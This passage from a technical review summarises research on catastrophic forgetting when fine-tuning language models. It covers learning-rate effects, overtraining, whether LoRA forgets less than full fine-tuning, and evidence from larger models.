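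They found support for this in SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights whose developers kept the learning rate constant until near the end of pretraining, then lowered it. The model's estimated curvature stayed flat and then rose sharply when the learning rate fell, and forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Experiments by Marek and colleagues also support this explanation, because among small models pretrained to the same English loss, those pretrained at a higher learning rate forgot less.

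The learning rate is unlikely to be the only cause, though. Springer and colleagues also pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, and lowered the rate to zero in every run. Models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. Springer and colleagues did not find overtraining in OLMo models with 7 billion weights after up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 2,500 when the problem appeared in OLMo-1B. This difference would fit an explanation based on capacity.

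### Whether low-rank adapters forget less

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, whose trainable add-on to each fixed weight matrix W is a product of two thin matrices:

W + (α/r) · B · A

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α scales their effect. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Because LoRA can change the network in fewer ways, one might expect it to forget less.

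*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that LoRA preserved old abilities better than full fine-tuning, though the size of the advantage depended on the new data. After continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, the score for old abilities was 0.617 with LoRA and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.616 and 0.613. Later, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA usually forgot less even when both methods did equally well on the new task, but that some choices of α and learning rate made it forget more.

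Marek and colleagues found the opposite when they trained their 205-million-weight model on web text and then on mathematics. LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. The studies differ in several ways, including model size and the amount of new data, but the learning rate probably matters most. Biderman and colleagues used the rate at which each method learned best. Marek and colleagues used the same low rate for every method, which limits forgetting during full fine-tuning but is probably too low for LoRA to learn well.

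*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) tested several learning rates for each method on GPT-2. When it compared the methods only at the rates where each learned best, it reproduced LoRA's previously reported advantage. Across all the rates, however, there was always a fully fine-tuned model that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. A comparison at one learning rate per method therefore can't show which method forgets less. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *PEFT-Arena* that researchers have judged such methods too much on the new skills a model gains and too little on the old ones it keeps.

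The output embeddings matter here too, because LoRA usually leaves them fixed. When Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Korean, LoRA reduced forgetting by only 12.0% and learning by 27.1%. Letting the output embeddings change at LoRA's learning rate, which was ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, increased forgetting 23-fold, from 0.121 to 2.820. The low rank also protected the model. In TinyLlama, the loss on old text rose by only 0.062 with LoRA at the tenfold rate, compared with the 5.13 mentioned earlier for ordinary training with frozen output embeddings.

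LoRA does not guarantee that a model will keep its earlier abilities. In *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds* (2025), after a Llama model with a billion weights was fine-tuned with LoRA, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 33.5% to 3.7%, while its accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning stayed at about 45%.

### Evidence from larger models

Evidence at the scale of the most capable deployed models is scarce. Marek and colleagues worked mainly with models of up to 46 million weights, and their findings on capacity, size and learning rates come only from these small models. Rofin and colleagues mostly used models with 1 to 3 billion weights. Joshi and colleagues repeated their main experiments on a model with 14 billion weights and again found that suitable settings gave similar gains with little or no forgetting. The largest models in the comparison by Tang and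 colleagues have 32 billion weights. Tang and colleagues tested models that people download, which others had already fine-tuned, so the comparison can't show how much of the loss better settings would have avoided.

Han and colleagues tested the widest range of sizes within one model family, from 160 million to 12 billion weights. After 40 million tokens of Korean, the loss on old text had risen by 1.45 in the smallest model and by about 0.1 in the two largest. The same amount of text is much smaller relative to a large model's size, so this doesn't show that large models are safe from forgetting. In longer runs at lower learning rates, forgetting kept growing between 40 and 160 million tokens, from 0.238 to 0.305 in the 6.9-billion-weight model and from 0.044 to 0.076 in the 12-billion-weight model.

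One experiment did involve a large commercial model, but without changing its weights. Tang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 Flash each question along with the answer of a small model fine-tuned on nutrition. Gemini's average error in estimating nutrients fell from 17.44 to 14.08, lower than that of either model alone. When they gave parent models the answers of their own fine-tuned versions, the parents gained 92.0% of the new skill on average and kept almost all their general abilities. Training can't make the parent forget, because its weights don't change, but the method requires two models to answer every question.
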